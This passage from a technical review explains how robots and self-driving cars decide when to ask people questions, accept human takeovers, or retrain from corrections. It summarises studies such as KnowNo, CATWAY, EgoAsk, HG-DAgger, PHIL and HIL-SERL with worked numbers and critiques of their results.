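Wang and colleagues also tested whether the car reproduced individual styles. They trained on 25 drivers and held back five, then reported detailed results for two from each group. A computer sorted the car's simulated drives by style, using 12 test routes per driver. It matched 11 of the 12 drives to the right group of drivers for each of the two drivers seen in training, and 10 of the 12 for each of the two new ones. For MORL-PD, an earlier method with adjustable weights for speed and comfort, it matched between three and seven of the 12. The results for new drivers suggest that a questionnaire could give a car a useful first estimate of someone's preferences before their first trip.

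Ten evaluators also rated how closely the car's driving resembled each person's own, with averages between 7.8 and 8.7 out of 10. Resemblance isn't the same as preference, since someone who follows other cars closely when driving may dislike it as a passenger. Many robotaxi passengers also don't drive, so a company would have to learn their preferences from comparisons of recorded trips or from ratings after each ride. Even the conservative car failed on more than a quarter of the routes, all of them in a simulator, so the method is far from ready for public roads. Language-based control is a little further along. Wang and colleagues describe *Talk2Drive*, in which a language model interpreted passengers' commands and reduced how often people took over the driving, though only in simple junction and parking scenarios with little traffic.

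A stored style would help most with the small, repeated losses that a myopic car never asks about, such as an uncomfortable following distance. It also reduces the need for questions about larger choices. In the earlier overtaking example, the car could gain up to 3 points by asking. If a profile makes the car 90% sure that the passenger is patient, it can gain at most 0.6 points. That is below the asking threshold of 1, so the car waits behind the slow car without asking. If this passenger has a flight to catch one day, they need to tell the car before the trip starts.

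## Task clarification: asking which job to do

A household robot gets its instructions before it starts, but they are often ambiguous. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a person who tells a robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. The wrong choice could damage the microwave or start a fire. The robot can ask "which bowl?" and continue with the same job once it has the answer.

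### Why "which bowl?" is a cheap question

There are only a few bowls, and ordinary words are enough to distinguish them. Choosing a bowl, unlike comparing two arm movements, doesn't require the person to predict anything, and a robot standing at a counter can usually wait for the answer. That single answer determines everything the robot does until the microwave door closes.

Suppose fetching the wrong thing wastes two minutes and a question takes ten seconds of someone's time. If the answer is reliable, asking saves time whenever the robot has more than about an 8% chance of being wrong without it. If the robot might break a vase that its owner would have to work 20 hours to replace, it should ask even if the chance is only one in 7,000. Mistakes with medicines or heat can do permanent harm, so the robot needs to be surer still before acting without asking.

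In those cases an answer may not be enough. If the person says "the metal one", the request is clear, but the metal bowl is no safer than before. Waiting for an answer can also be dangerous, for instance if someone asks the robot to take "the pan" off the stove and one of two pans is burning.

Most instructions leave out something, and a robot that asked about every omission would be exhausting. Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025), in *AmbiK*, collected 1,000 ambiguous kitchen instructions, each paired with a clear version, and sorted them by the knowledge that would resolve them:

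- In 42% of the pairs, the gap concerns a preference, such as whether to pour the coffee into the ceramic mug or the glass one. They think the robot should always ask.
- In 42.5%, common sense should fill the gap. Nobody wants a robot to ask whether to wash the vegetables for a salad.
- In 15.5%, the gap concerns safety, such as which plate can go in the microwave. The robot should usually know, but people mind an obvious question less when safety is involved.

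### A cut-off from calibration cases

Ren and colleagues' method, KnowNo, gives a robot a statistical rule for when to ask:

1. A language model reads a description of the scene and the instruction, and proposes four possible next actions. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. The probability it assigns to each letter is its confidence in that option. (The probability of a whole sentence would depend too much on its length.)
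3. The robot keeps every option whose confidence reaches a cut-off.
4. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. If several are left, it asks the person to choose between them.

The cut-off comes from *conformal prediction*, a technique that uses a model's confidence to build a list of options with a known chance of including the right one. Engineers first collect calibration cases for which they know the right option. They score each case as 1 minus the model's confidence in that option. With N cases and an error allowance of ε, they sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

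With 99 cases and an allowance of 15%, the cutoff is the 85th smallest score. If the cutoff is 0.7, the robot keeps options with a confidence of at least 0.3. Suppose the model's confidences in a new case are 0.45, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.05 (ignoring the fifth option). The robot keeps the first two options and asks about them. With confidences of 0.80, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04, it would act without asking. If all four were close to 0.25, it would keep none and stop.

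The rule works because the new case is drawn from the same source as the calibration cases. Its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places among the calibration scores, so there is an 85% chance that it is no higher than the 85th lowest, in which case the right option is on the robot's list. That chance stays the same even if the model's confidences are badly wrong, because a worse model produces a lower cut-off and longer lists.

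### What the guarantee covers

If the person always picks the right option when it is on the list, the robot chooses the right action in at least 85% of cases, averaged over possible calibration sets. With one particular set of 99 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 77% to 91%. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 cases and lowered the error allowance from 15% to about 11%, so that the rate is at least 85% for 99% of calibration sets. Labelling the 400 cases took them about an hour and a half for single decisions and four hours for tasks with several steps.

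For those longer tasks, they score each calibration case by the step where the model was least confident in the right action, so that the guarantee applies to the whole task. If it applied separately to each step, a robot that was right on 95% of steps would complete only about 60% of ten-step tasks without a mistake.

The guarantee also holds only if deployment cases resemble the calibration cases. If engineers calibrate a robot in kitchens with three bowls and then sell it to a restaurant, the 85% guarantee no longer applies.

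Even in a familiar kitchen, the error allowance treats all mistakes equally. If one instruction in ten involves heat, medicine or something fragile, the robot could get all of those wrong and still be right 90% of the time. A designer can calibrate separately on dangerous instructions with a much smaller allowance, but this takes more data. An allowance of 0.1% requires at least 999 dangerous cases with known answers.

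### How often the robot had to ask

Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with a simpler rule that adds options to the list, most confident first, until their total confidence passes a set level. They adjusted that level so that both methods planned equally well in simulation, then tested both on real robots. In one test, an arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes. In the other, a mobile robot put away or threw out objects in an office kitchen.

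| Test and method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo (target 75%) | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting, simpler rule | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting, never asking | 41% | 38% | – |
| Kitchen, KnowNo (target 85%) | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, simpler rule | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen, never asking | 62% | 51% | – |

Asking roughly doubled the success rate in sorting. In the kitchen, the plans met the target but task completion fell short of it, because the guarantee holds only if the robot can carry out whatever it decides to do.

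The robot still asked in two-thirds of the kitchen tasks. Many of the instructions were deliberately ambiguous, so it might ask less often in a real household. But KnowNo makes up for a poor model by interrupting people more. When Ren and colleagues replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, which favoured some letters over others, the plans still met the target, but the robot asked in 86% of tasks.

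*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) describes the same problem in overconfident models. Suppose that in 15 of the 99 calibration cases, the model gives the right option a confidence of 0.02 or less. The cut-off then falls to 0.02 or lower, so nearly every option meets the cut-off in nearly every case, and the robot keeps asking.

*CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) deals with this during training, by fine-tuning the language model with an extra penalty whenever a wrong action passes the cut-off along with the right one. The tests used a small model in a grid world, with instructions such as "put the yellow ball next to the red key" and a target of 95%. Before fine-tuning, the model needed help at every step. Most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning, which made the model better at the job and reduced help to 12.7% of steps. Adding the penalty reduced it to 9.7%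 and raised the share of tasks completed without any question from 41.2% to 49.8%.

Wang and colleagues then tested the model on a different grid, with traffic cones, hydrants and cars, using the same cut-off. The guarantee no longer applied, but 98.1% of the 80 tasks still had a correct plan, and the robot asked at 6% of steps. The cut-off may have still worked so well because both settings were small grids with the same four kinds of task.

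KnowNo and two related methods all performed poorly when Ivanova and colleagues tested them on the harder instructions in their kitchen dataset. KnowNo's original tasks were mostly single steps with three or four objects in view, whereas the ambiguous instructions in the kitchen dataset average 21 words. Ivanova and colleagues suspect that a language model's probabilities are a poor measure of its uncertainty, although the newest model they tested dates from 2024.

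### When one mistake is worse than another

A different way to protect against the dangerous mistakes is to put a price on each of them. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, does this for a robot that can carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse it:

| | Clear | Ambiguous | Impossible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry it out | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

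The robot estimates the probability of each column and takes the action with the lowest expected loss. If an instruction is 90% likely to be clear and 10% likely to be ambiguous, the expected loss is 0.5 for carrying it out and 0.9 for asking, so the robot carries it out. If the other 10% is instead the chance that the instruction is unsafe, the expected loss is 2 for carrying it out and 1.1 for asking, so the robot asks. A conformal rule with a cut-off of 0.3 would carry out the instruction in both cases.

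To estimate the probabilities, Derner's method takes ten answers from a language model, adds the model's own ratings of ambiguity, infeasibility and risk, and corrects the result using 432 labelled household instructions. Derner tested it with three small models, each with and without a reasoning step, and compared it with a KnowNo-style rule that chose between the same four conditions:

| Average cost per instruction | Derner's method | KnowNo-style rule |
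|---|---|---|
| New household instructions | 0.277 | 0.399 |
| Factory cell and mobile robot | 0.052 | 0.053 |
| Smart-home benchmark | 0.120 | 0.105 |

The household advantage was statistically significant for only two of the six model set-ups, and the methods did not differ significantly outside the household. Neither method carried out any of the 142 unsafe instructions. Derner's method was also more cautious with clear household instructions, carrying out only 72% of them immediately, compared with 92% when the model simply chose an action. All of these tests used text rather than a physical robot.

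Derner also showed how calibration can fail in a new setting. In one set-up, the robot relied only on the vote among the ten answers. On household instructions, 38 of the 199 unanimous votes for "clear" were wrong, so asking anyway was reasonable. In the factory and mobile-robot settings, all 42 such votes were right, but the robot still asked every time because its threshold came from the household cases. A robot will ask too many questions if its calibration cases are too hard, and be overconfident if they are too easy.

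### Leaving time between questions

All of these rules treat each instruction separately, so a robot could ask three questions in a minute if three decisions were unclear. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) penalize a question more heavily if the robot has just asked one. Their robot helps someone cook but doesn't know the recipe. The person says something vague, such as "I want a quick Italian dinner", and starts boiling water, while a language model updates a list of dishes they might be making.

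The interruption cost starts at C_max immediately after a question and falls in a straight line to C_min over a period T:

C(t) = C_max − (C_max − C_min) × t/T

where t is the time since the last question. After T, it stays at C_min. The robot asks when

H > C(t) × log n

where n is the number of dishes on the list and H is the entropy of the robot's belief about them. Dividing H by log n gives an uncertainty between 0, when the robot is sure, and 1, when all the dishes are equally likely.

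Suppose the cost of asking falls from 0.9 to 0.3 over six steps of the recipe, and there are four possible dishes. If the dishes are equally likely, the uncertainty is 1 and the robot can ask again at once. If it gives one dish 70% and the others 10% each, the uncertainty is 0.68, so it waits until the third step after its last question. If it gives one dish 97%, the uncertainty is 0.12 and it never asks.

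The robot decides to ask before it works out which question should reduce its uncertainty most. Like the uncertainty trigger described earlier, it may therefore interrupt to ask about the sauce even when the next step is to boil water regardless of the answer.

Ghose and colleagues simulated 967 cooking sessions with recipes that averaged 23 steps. Without questions, the robot took 4.9 unnecessary steps per session and its best guess at the dish was right 57.5% of the time. With questions, it took 4.1 unnecessary steps and was right 75.2% of the time, or 3.1 and 78.9% with a larger language model. It asked about 1.9 questions per session. (The paper also puts the last wrong guess 6–7% of the way through a session, which is hard to reconcile with guesses that were right less than 80% of the time.)

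The simulated cooks never made mistakes or changed their minds. Ghose and colleagues ran only three trials with real people, all from their own research group, and the robot needed 12 to 14 seconds of computation at each step. These trials can't show whether the interruption penalty matches what people find annoying.

### During the activity or afterwards

In *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), smart glasses show a household robot what the wearer sees, and the robot asks about the objects the wearer is handling, for example "What do you usually drink from this cup?" The robot stores the answer so that it can fetch the right cup another day, and doesn't need it for anything it is doing at the time.

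Eighteen people each tidied three sets of five objects in a laboratory furnished as a home. In one round, they decided for themselves what to tell the robot as they tidied. In another, the robot asked its questions during the tidying, and in another it waited until they had finished. Hu and colleagues varied the order of the rounds and had the robot seek the same kinds of information in both questioning rounds, with at most three questions per object. Participants rated each round from 1 to 7, where higher numbers mean a greater burden:

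| | No questions from the robot | Questions during | Questions afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall workload | 3.13 | 3.09 | 3.01 |
| Working out what the robot still needed to know | 4.67 | 2.72 | 2.87 |
| Having to recall how they had handled an object | 3.94 | 3.56 | 5.33 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 3.20 | 2.28 |
| People who ranked it first | 2 | 11 | 5 |

The robot's questions, whether during the task or between runs, saved people from guessing what it didn't know. With questions during the task, people also didn't have to think back. As one participant said, "The thing is right in my hand." That difference is fairly convincing (p = 0.004), although it rests on a single questionnaire item.

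The evidence that questions during the task interrupt people more than questions afterwards is tentative. The direct comparison gave p = 0.046, but the test across all three rounds gave p = 0.096, and a standard correction for three comparisons would raise the first figure to about 0.14. With 18 people, the study could easily have missed a real difference, so it doesn't show that questions during the task are harmless either. Some participants noticed the interruptions but accepted them because they disliked having to remember things later, while others preferred to finish first and answer somewhere comfortable.

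The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the later questions also came all at once and after people had left the table. Hu and colleagues didn't check whether the answers were accurate. The participants were aged 19 to 33 and had nothing urgent to do, so the results may not apply to a parent cooking dinner with a toddler in the room.

Still, the interviews suggest a way to decide which questions can wait. One participant wanted the robot to ask immediately about things that end up in different places, but saw no need for this with things that have a fixed home. People forget within minutes where they put down a pair of scissors, but they will still know tonight which mug is theirs. A robot can therefore save questions about lasting facts for a quiet moment.

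A late question has the disadvantages of both approaches, because it interrupts the person's current activity and makes them think back to an earlier one. Another participant had already moved on to other objects while the robot was still asking about the first one. Hu and colleagues recommend that the robot check just before speaking whether the person can still answer conveniently, and postpone or drop the question if not. The interruption cost that Ghose and colleagues use would not reflect this problem, because it depends only on the time since the last question, not on what the person is doing.

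If a robot is unsure which of two bowls to use, it has to ask during the run because it needs the answer to continue. Between runs, it can ask a broader question, such as whether the plastic bowl is always the one for the microwave, so that it doesn't have to ask "which bowl?" every evening.

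## Manipulation: answers, corrections and retraining

After choosing the right bowl, a robot still has to pick it up without tipping it. If its hand approaches at a bad angle, the owner can see the problem but would struggle to describe the right movement or to choose between two small turns of the joints. It is often simpler for the owner to take the controls and make the movement. Much of the recent work on robot arms therefore uses interventions in situations where a car would ask a question.

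A robot can also get into positions that a person would never have reached. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) point out in *ThriftyDAgger* that preferences and suggested actions may then be unreliable, because people find it hard to judge what to do next without trying it.

### What one answer and one intervention tell the robot

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a mug of coffee towards a shelf, and its planned path crosses a laptop. The robot could ask, "Over the laptop or around it?" The answer is one of two options, so it carries at most one bit of information, or about half a bit if people answer correctly 88% of the time.

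If the owner instead takes over for two seconds, and the arm records 20 actions a second, the robot gets 40 actions. Each action specifies a position, an orientation and whether the gripper is open, so the 40 actions contain about 280 numbers. Most of these numbers are predictable from their neighbours, but together they describe a path the robot can copy.

The robot can't tell from the path alone why the owner steered the arm around the laptop. The owner may have worried that coffee would spill on it, or the arm may have been blocking the screen. If the robot asks about spills, it can apply the answer to a phone or a stack of papers too.

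| | One answer | One intervention |
|---|---|---|
| What the robot gets | A choice between options it already had | A movement that it may never have produced |
| Who completes the difficult part | The robot | The person |
| What must exist beforehand | A trained behaviour for each option | A safe way to hand over control |
| What the person needs | Enough understanding to choose | A clear view and practice with the controls |
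| Likely mistake | Misreading an option | Moving clumsily or too late |

Moving a robot's arm usually takes more physical effort than answering a question, as in the study by Merker and colleagues. Someone also has to notice that help is needed. An owner who watches the mug pass over the laptop and does nothing probably doesn't mind, but the robot can't infer anything from the silence of an owner in another room.

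### Who decides when the person takes over

The simplest way to learn from a person is *behaviour cloning*, which trains a policy to copy recorded demonstrations. Small errors can take the policy into situations that the demonstrations never covered, where it makes larger errors. DAgger, an older method, addresses this by asking the expert which action to take in situations that the learner reaches. However, the machine may not carry out the action the expert chooses, much like a car whose steering wheel responds only some of the time.

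*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) gives the person full control instead. The person watches, takes over when the situation looks unsafe, and keeps control until they hand it back. The method records only the person's actions during these takeovers, and retrains the policy after each round. In a simulated test of driving around stationary cars, it learned faster and more stably than DAgger or behaviour cloning. But the person has to watch all the time, and Kelly and colleagues say the method is unsuitable where people can't recognise danger and react quickly.

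Robot-gated methods free the person to do something else. An early one, SafeDAgger, predicts whether the robot's next action would differ too much from the person's. It hands over control when the predicted difference is large and takes control back when it is small, which can lead to many very short takeovers. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, show why this is a problem by defining the burden on the person as

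burden = L × C + D

where C is the number of switches of control in either direction, D is the number of actions the person performs, and L is the time one switch takes, measured in actions. Ten takeovers of two actions each cost 20L + 20, while two takeovers of ten actions each cost 4L + 20. If the person has to put down a book and walk over, so that L is 5, the burdens are 120 and 40.

LazyDAgger therefore makes it harder for the robot to regain control than to lose it. During a takeover, it compares the person's actions with those the robot would have taken, and it returns control only when the difference falls below a stricter limit. On a real fabric-folding task, it succeeded in eight of ten attempts, compared with two for SafeDAgger. Control switched 21 times instead of 53, but the person performed 43 actions instead of 34. By the formula, LazyDAgger is less of a burden whenever a switch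 takes more than about 0.28 times as long as an action. The policy didn't learn during this test, so the improvement came entirely from better-timed help.

ThriftyDAgger adds a budget. A designer states how often the robot may request help, for instance at 1% of steps, and the robot requests it in either of two situations:

- The situation is *novel*. Several copies of the policy, trained on different samples of the data, propose very different actions.
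- The situation is *risky*. A learned estimate of the chance of finishing the task is low, even if the situation is familiar. Threading a ring over a peg is an example.

The method sets one limit for novelty and one for risk, each so that about 1% of past situations would exceed it. Together, the two limits can trigger more requests than the 1% budget. In a simulated peg task, novelty triggered a request at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%, for a total of nearly 2%.

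The trained policy then succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger and 48 for LazyDAgger. Removing either criterion reduced this to 49 successes. Part of the advantage over HG-DAgger may come from extra teaching, because the person performed about 44 actions per successful training episode with ThriftyDAgger and 20 with HG-DAgger.

Ten people also supervised three simulated robots at once. They played a card-matching game whenever no robot needed them under the robot-gated methods, but had to watch the robots throughout under HG-DAgger.

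| Average per session | HG-DAgger | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 10.6 | 22.1 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Actions by the person | 198 | 234 | 220 | 179 |
| Tasks the robots completed | 5.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 9.2 |
| Card pairs found | – | 17.7 | 20.9 | 33.0 |

Researchers now use these methods mostly as baselines, but newer methods must still make the decisions that the older ones formalised. VR-DAgger (2026), for example, uses uncertainty to select parts of a robot's attempts for a person to correct in virtual reality. Like SPARQ, these rules cannot detect when a robot performs a task competently but violates a preference, such as an owner's wish to keep mugs away from laptops.

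### A preview of the next movement

With HG-DAgger, the person reacts to what the robot is already doing. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, show the person the next movement in advance. Their method, PHIL, works as follows:

1. Engineers train a base policy on a few demonstrations.
2. An operator wears a headset while the robot works. Two coloured trails, overlaid on the real scene, show where the tips of the gripper are about to go.
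3. If the trails lead towards a mistake, the operator holds down a trigger and steers the arm.
4. The software continues to query the policy during the takeover, and the headset shows what the policy would do from the arm's new position.
5. When the preview looks right, the operator releases the trigger and the policy continues.
6. After five such episodes, the software pairs the rejected predictions with what the robot actually did, and engineers retrain the policy on these pairs.

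The robot carries out 20 actions a second. The policy predicts 30 actions at a time and makes a new prediction after every ten, so the operator sees between 1 and 1.5 seconds ahead. That may be enough time to notice a hand heading for the wrong object and press a trigger, but not to read a question and consider two options.

PHIL turns an intervention into preference data by pairing the policy's predictions with the movement that actually followed. Suppose the operator takes over just as a new prediction appears and steers for two seconds. The policy makes a prediction every half second, so it makes four in that time. The operator released the trigger after seeing the last one, so PHIL counts it as accepted and leaves it out. It pairs each of the other three with the next 1.5 seconds of actual movement, and treats the movement as preferred. The prediction and the movement start from the same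 physical position, which is rarely true of two recorded clips.

The third pair runs half a second past the release, so its preferred half includes some of the policy's own actions. A very short takeover may produce no pairs.

For retraining, let ℓ(A) be the policy's *imitation loss* on a movement A, which is lower the better the policy reproduces that movement. PHIL computes

Δ = ℓ(rejected movement) − ℓ(executed movement)

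and minimises

imitation loss on the original demonstrations − λ × average of log σ(βΔ)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), β controls how sharply the loss responds to a difference, and λ sets the weight of the preferences. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with imitation losses in place of Q-values. Suppose β = 1 and the policy has a loss of 0.4 on the rejected movement and 0.9 on the executed one. Then Δ is −0.5 and the penalty is 0.97. If training reverses the two losses, the penalty falls to 0.47.

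The policy can also reduce the penalty just by getting worse at reproducing the rejected movement, without learning what to do instead. The loss term for the original demonstrations partly protects against this.

Jiang and colleagues keep the policy fixed while they collect corrections. If the operator prevents a bad grasp in the first episode, the robot is just as likely to attempt it in the second. The intervention helps immediately, but the robot doesn't learn from it until the policy is retrained on the batch of corrections.

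### Where PHIL's improvement comes from

Jiang and colleagues tested PHIL on a real arm with four tasks: picking up a banana, folding a towel, putting a carrot in a pot, and putting a lemon in a drawer. They used two kinds of policy. A *diffusion policy* generates a movement by gradually refining random noise. X-VLA is a *vision-language-action model*, a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions.

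With five correction episodes per condition, average success with the diffusion policy was 44.0% for HG-DAgger and 70.3% for PHIL. With X-VLA, the averages were 57.8% and 76.9%. X-VLA's results varied a lot between tasks (each figure averages three base policies, trained on 10, 20 and 30 demonstrations):

| X-VLA | Before corrections | HG-DAgger | PHIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towel | 43% | 45% | 69% |
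| Carrot | 51% | 60% | 67% |
| Lemon | 1% | 68% | 95% |

This comparison changes two things at once. PHIL's operator had the preview and its training used the preference loss, while HG-DAgger's operator had no preview and its training simply copied the corrections. Jiang and colleagues therefore also tested the combinations separately, using diffusion policies trained on the fewest demonstrations. Averaged over the four tasks, the success rates were:

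| | Corrections without preview | Corrections with preview | Mixture of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the corrections | 37% | 40% | 52% |
| Preference loss | 31% | 54% | 12% |

The preview alone made little difference when the policy copied the corrections, and the preference loss didn't help without the preview. Together they reached 54%. But copying a mixture of three episodes without the preview and two with it reached 52% without the preference loss. Each average covers 100 attempts, so a two-point difference is too small to show which method is better. A team that already uses HG-DAgger could try mixing corrections made with and without the preview before adopting a new training objective.

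The 12% is more worrying, because with mixed data the preference loss did worse on every task than with either kind of data alone, and the robot never completed the carrot task. The reason isn't clear. Operators will sometimes notice a mistake too late even with a preview, so some mixing seems hard to avoid. Before relying on PHIL, a designer should find out how many late corrections it can tolerate.

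Early corrections also made policies less likely to back up and try again when nothing had gone wrong, a habit they can learn from late corrections. In 120 successful episodes, policies that copied late corrections made 214 unnecessary recovery movements, compared with 21 for those that copied early ones. Because the count includes only successful episodes, it doesn't show which policies recover better from a real mistake. Late corrections may still help policies do that, and a method called RaC (2025) deliberately collects recoveries for long tasks.

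### Learning while the robot practises

Other systems update the policy while the robot is still practising. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes one called HIL-SERL. An operator first records successes and failures to train a classifier that recognises from camera images when the task is complete. The operator then gives 20 to 30 demonstrations.

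After that, two programs run at the same time. One controls the robot with the current policy and lets the operator take over using a 3D mouse. The other trains on the growing data and periodically sends back an improved policy. Half of each training batch comes from the robot's recent experience, and half from a store of demonstrations and interventions. The reward depends only on whether the classifier detects success.

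Luo and colleagues trained 12 policies, most of them in between 1 and 2.5 hours, and every one succeeded in all 100 test attempts. The comparison policies averaged 49.7%. Ten of these used HG-DAgger with the same number of episodes and a similar number of interventions, and the other two learned from demonstrations only. Some of the results were:

| Task | Training time | HG-DAgger: success, time per attempt | HIL-SERL: success, time per attempt |
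|---|---|---|---|
| Installing a solid-state drive | 1 h | 79%, 6.7 s | 100%, 3.3 s |
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 h | 29%, 8.3 s | 100%, 4.8 s |
| Attaching a dashboard part with two arms | 2 h | 41%, 20.3 s | 100%, 8.8 s |
| Picking up and plugging in a USB cable | 2.5 h | 26%, 13.4 s | 100%, 6.7 s |
| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 h | 2%, 9.1 s | 100%, 7.2 s |

A policy that succeeds 100 times out of 100 could still have a true success rate of about 96%. These figures also aren't directly comparable with PHIL's, because the tasks differ and PHIL used only five correction episodes, whereas HIL-SERL's robots practised for hours.

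Interventions were essential for the harder tasks. With 200 demonstrations and no interventions, the same learning method succeeded in 48% of attempts at the memory card task and none at the dashboard task. In the tasks Luo and colleagues plot, the share of each episode's steps that are interventions falls to zero by the end of training. They advise operators to make specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore. If an operator keeps making long interventions that finish the job, the robot can overestimate how well its own actions are working.

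HIL-SERL uses interventions mainly as hints about how to succeed. The robot is free to find a faster way, and it usually did. That is an advantage when inserting a memory card, but not when an owner takes over to show that they want the soup carried slowly. The robot may speed up again with practice, because the classifier rewards only delivery. To preserve the owner's preference, the reward would have to include it.

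Newer systems build on this design, including the one mentioned earlier that needed about an hour of training per task. *ReF-HIL* (2026) uses the actions people chose to shape the robot's estimates of how good each action is. It starts from 20 demonstrations per task, and its tests cover precise assembly and handling flexible objects.

Researchers are also applying such methods to large pretrained models. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) describes two examples: ConRFT, which combines behaviour cloning with learned Q-values, and HAPO, which uses interventions to steer a model away from unwanted movements. The paper criticises these systems for learning the whole task by reinforcement learning without separating its stages. An arm may need hours of practice to insert a plug, for instance, but not to carry it across the table.

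Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, also trained its π*0.6 model (2025) from experience and corrections. Forgetting is a bigger risk in such a model than in a single-task policy because the same weights control many skills.

### Robots that follow personal preferences

The corrections described so far mostly teach a robot to complete a task. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) separately measures whether a robot completes a task and whether it does so the way a particular person wants. Its simulated benchmark has 312 tasks and three kinds of preference. Some preferences concern the path, such as keeping away from part of a table, and some concern technique, such as placing a mug with its handle outward. Others come from a description of the user. For example, if the user likes to protect their furniture, the robot should put their mug on a coaster.

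The best of six existing models, π0.5, completed 97.5% of the tasks with a path preference and all of those with a technique preference. It scored only 24% and 25% for satisfying these preferences, even though the instructions stated them. Asking the owner would achieve little in such a case, because the robot can't yet act on the answer.

After fine-tuning on demonstrations of the preferences, a π0.5 model scored 82% for satisfying them in object layouts it had trained on, but 28% in new ones. It completed only 37% of the tasks in the new layouts, so much of the drop came from failing at the tasks themselves. Varying the training scenes improved preference satisfaction more than adding demonstrations of the same scenes.

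The best time for a robot to ask a question may be when its instructions conflict. When a preference was incompatible with the task, the robot completed the task in 33% of attempts, followed the preference in 29%, and did neither in 38%. A person could have said whether the task or the preference mattered more. Li and colleagues leave the timing of questions to future work.

*Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (Hong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what is needed for mid-run questions. Its robot obeys short commands such as "grasp low", and the same commands work on new tasks. The robot first learns to follow each preference and to recognise it in a recording, using demonstrations with preference labels. It then labels the demonstrations of a new task itself and trains on them. These demonstrations must still show each style, because labelling can't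 add movements that weren't recorded.

Hong and colleagues tested whether a real robot arm that had learned to keep a preferred distance from obstacles while carrying objects could do the same while pushing a bowl. They also tested whether it could transfer a choice between direct and bank shots from air hockey to billiards. The robot followed the command in 37 of 40 attempts, compared with 21 of 40 after ordinary fine-tuning. The robot doesn't ask questions, but it already has a trained behaviour for each answer. Software could ask "Near the glass or well away from it?" and pass the answer to the policy as a command.

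The options also suit a person better than those in the simulated block-pushing test by Myers and colleagues, where each choice was between two raw movements.

### Which jobs suit a question

Personal preferences about where and how to place objects are the best ones to ask about during a run. Where a mug belongs and which way its handle should face depend on the owner, take only a few words to explain, and don't require a new skill if the robot has practised the alternatives. The robot can usually wait for the answer and can store it for next time. The results from LIBERO-PeRM suggest that in an unfamiliar kitchen, the robot should also check that it can carry out both options before offering them.

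With fragile objects, the most useful question for the robot to ask may be whether it should attempt the job at all. Even a small chance of breakage can justify a short interruption, as with the vase earlier, and the owner can then move the object themselves. Asking them to choose between two grips would help only if one were much safer and the owner knew which. The robot should practice on cheap substitutes, since trial and error with the real objects would be expensive.

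One-off jobs rarely justify training. Suppose an operator can fit a timing belt by remote control in ten seconds. In the six hours that HIL-SERL needed to learn the task, the operator could fit 2,160 belts. Remote control therefore makes sense for a workshop that needs 50 belts, and training makes sense for a factory that needs 50,000. The break-even reasoning is the same as for whole runs, except that the operator is also busy for part of the training. If the robot already has the skill and only the owner's wishes are unknown, asking a question takes less effort than remote control or training.

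Retraining suits repeated skills for which success means the same thing to everyone, such as inserting a plug or closing a drawer. Corrections from many users can go into the same policy, and users gain nothing from being asked about the wrist angle every time.

The two kinds of learning can interfere with each other. Before Hong and colleagues adapted their policy to two new simulated tasks, it followed preference commands in 80% and 88% of attempts. Ordinary fine-tuning on the new tasks reduced this to 52% and 50%, roughly what a robot would score if it ignored the command. When they added the robot's own preference labels to the same demonstrations, the figures were 83% and 90%. An engineer who retrains an arm to do its job better therefore has to check that it still does what people ask, because otherwise it may keep asking for preferences but no longer act on the answers.
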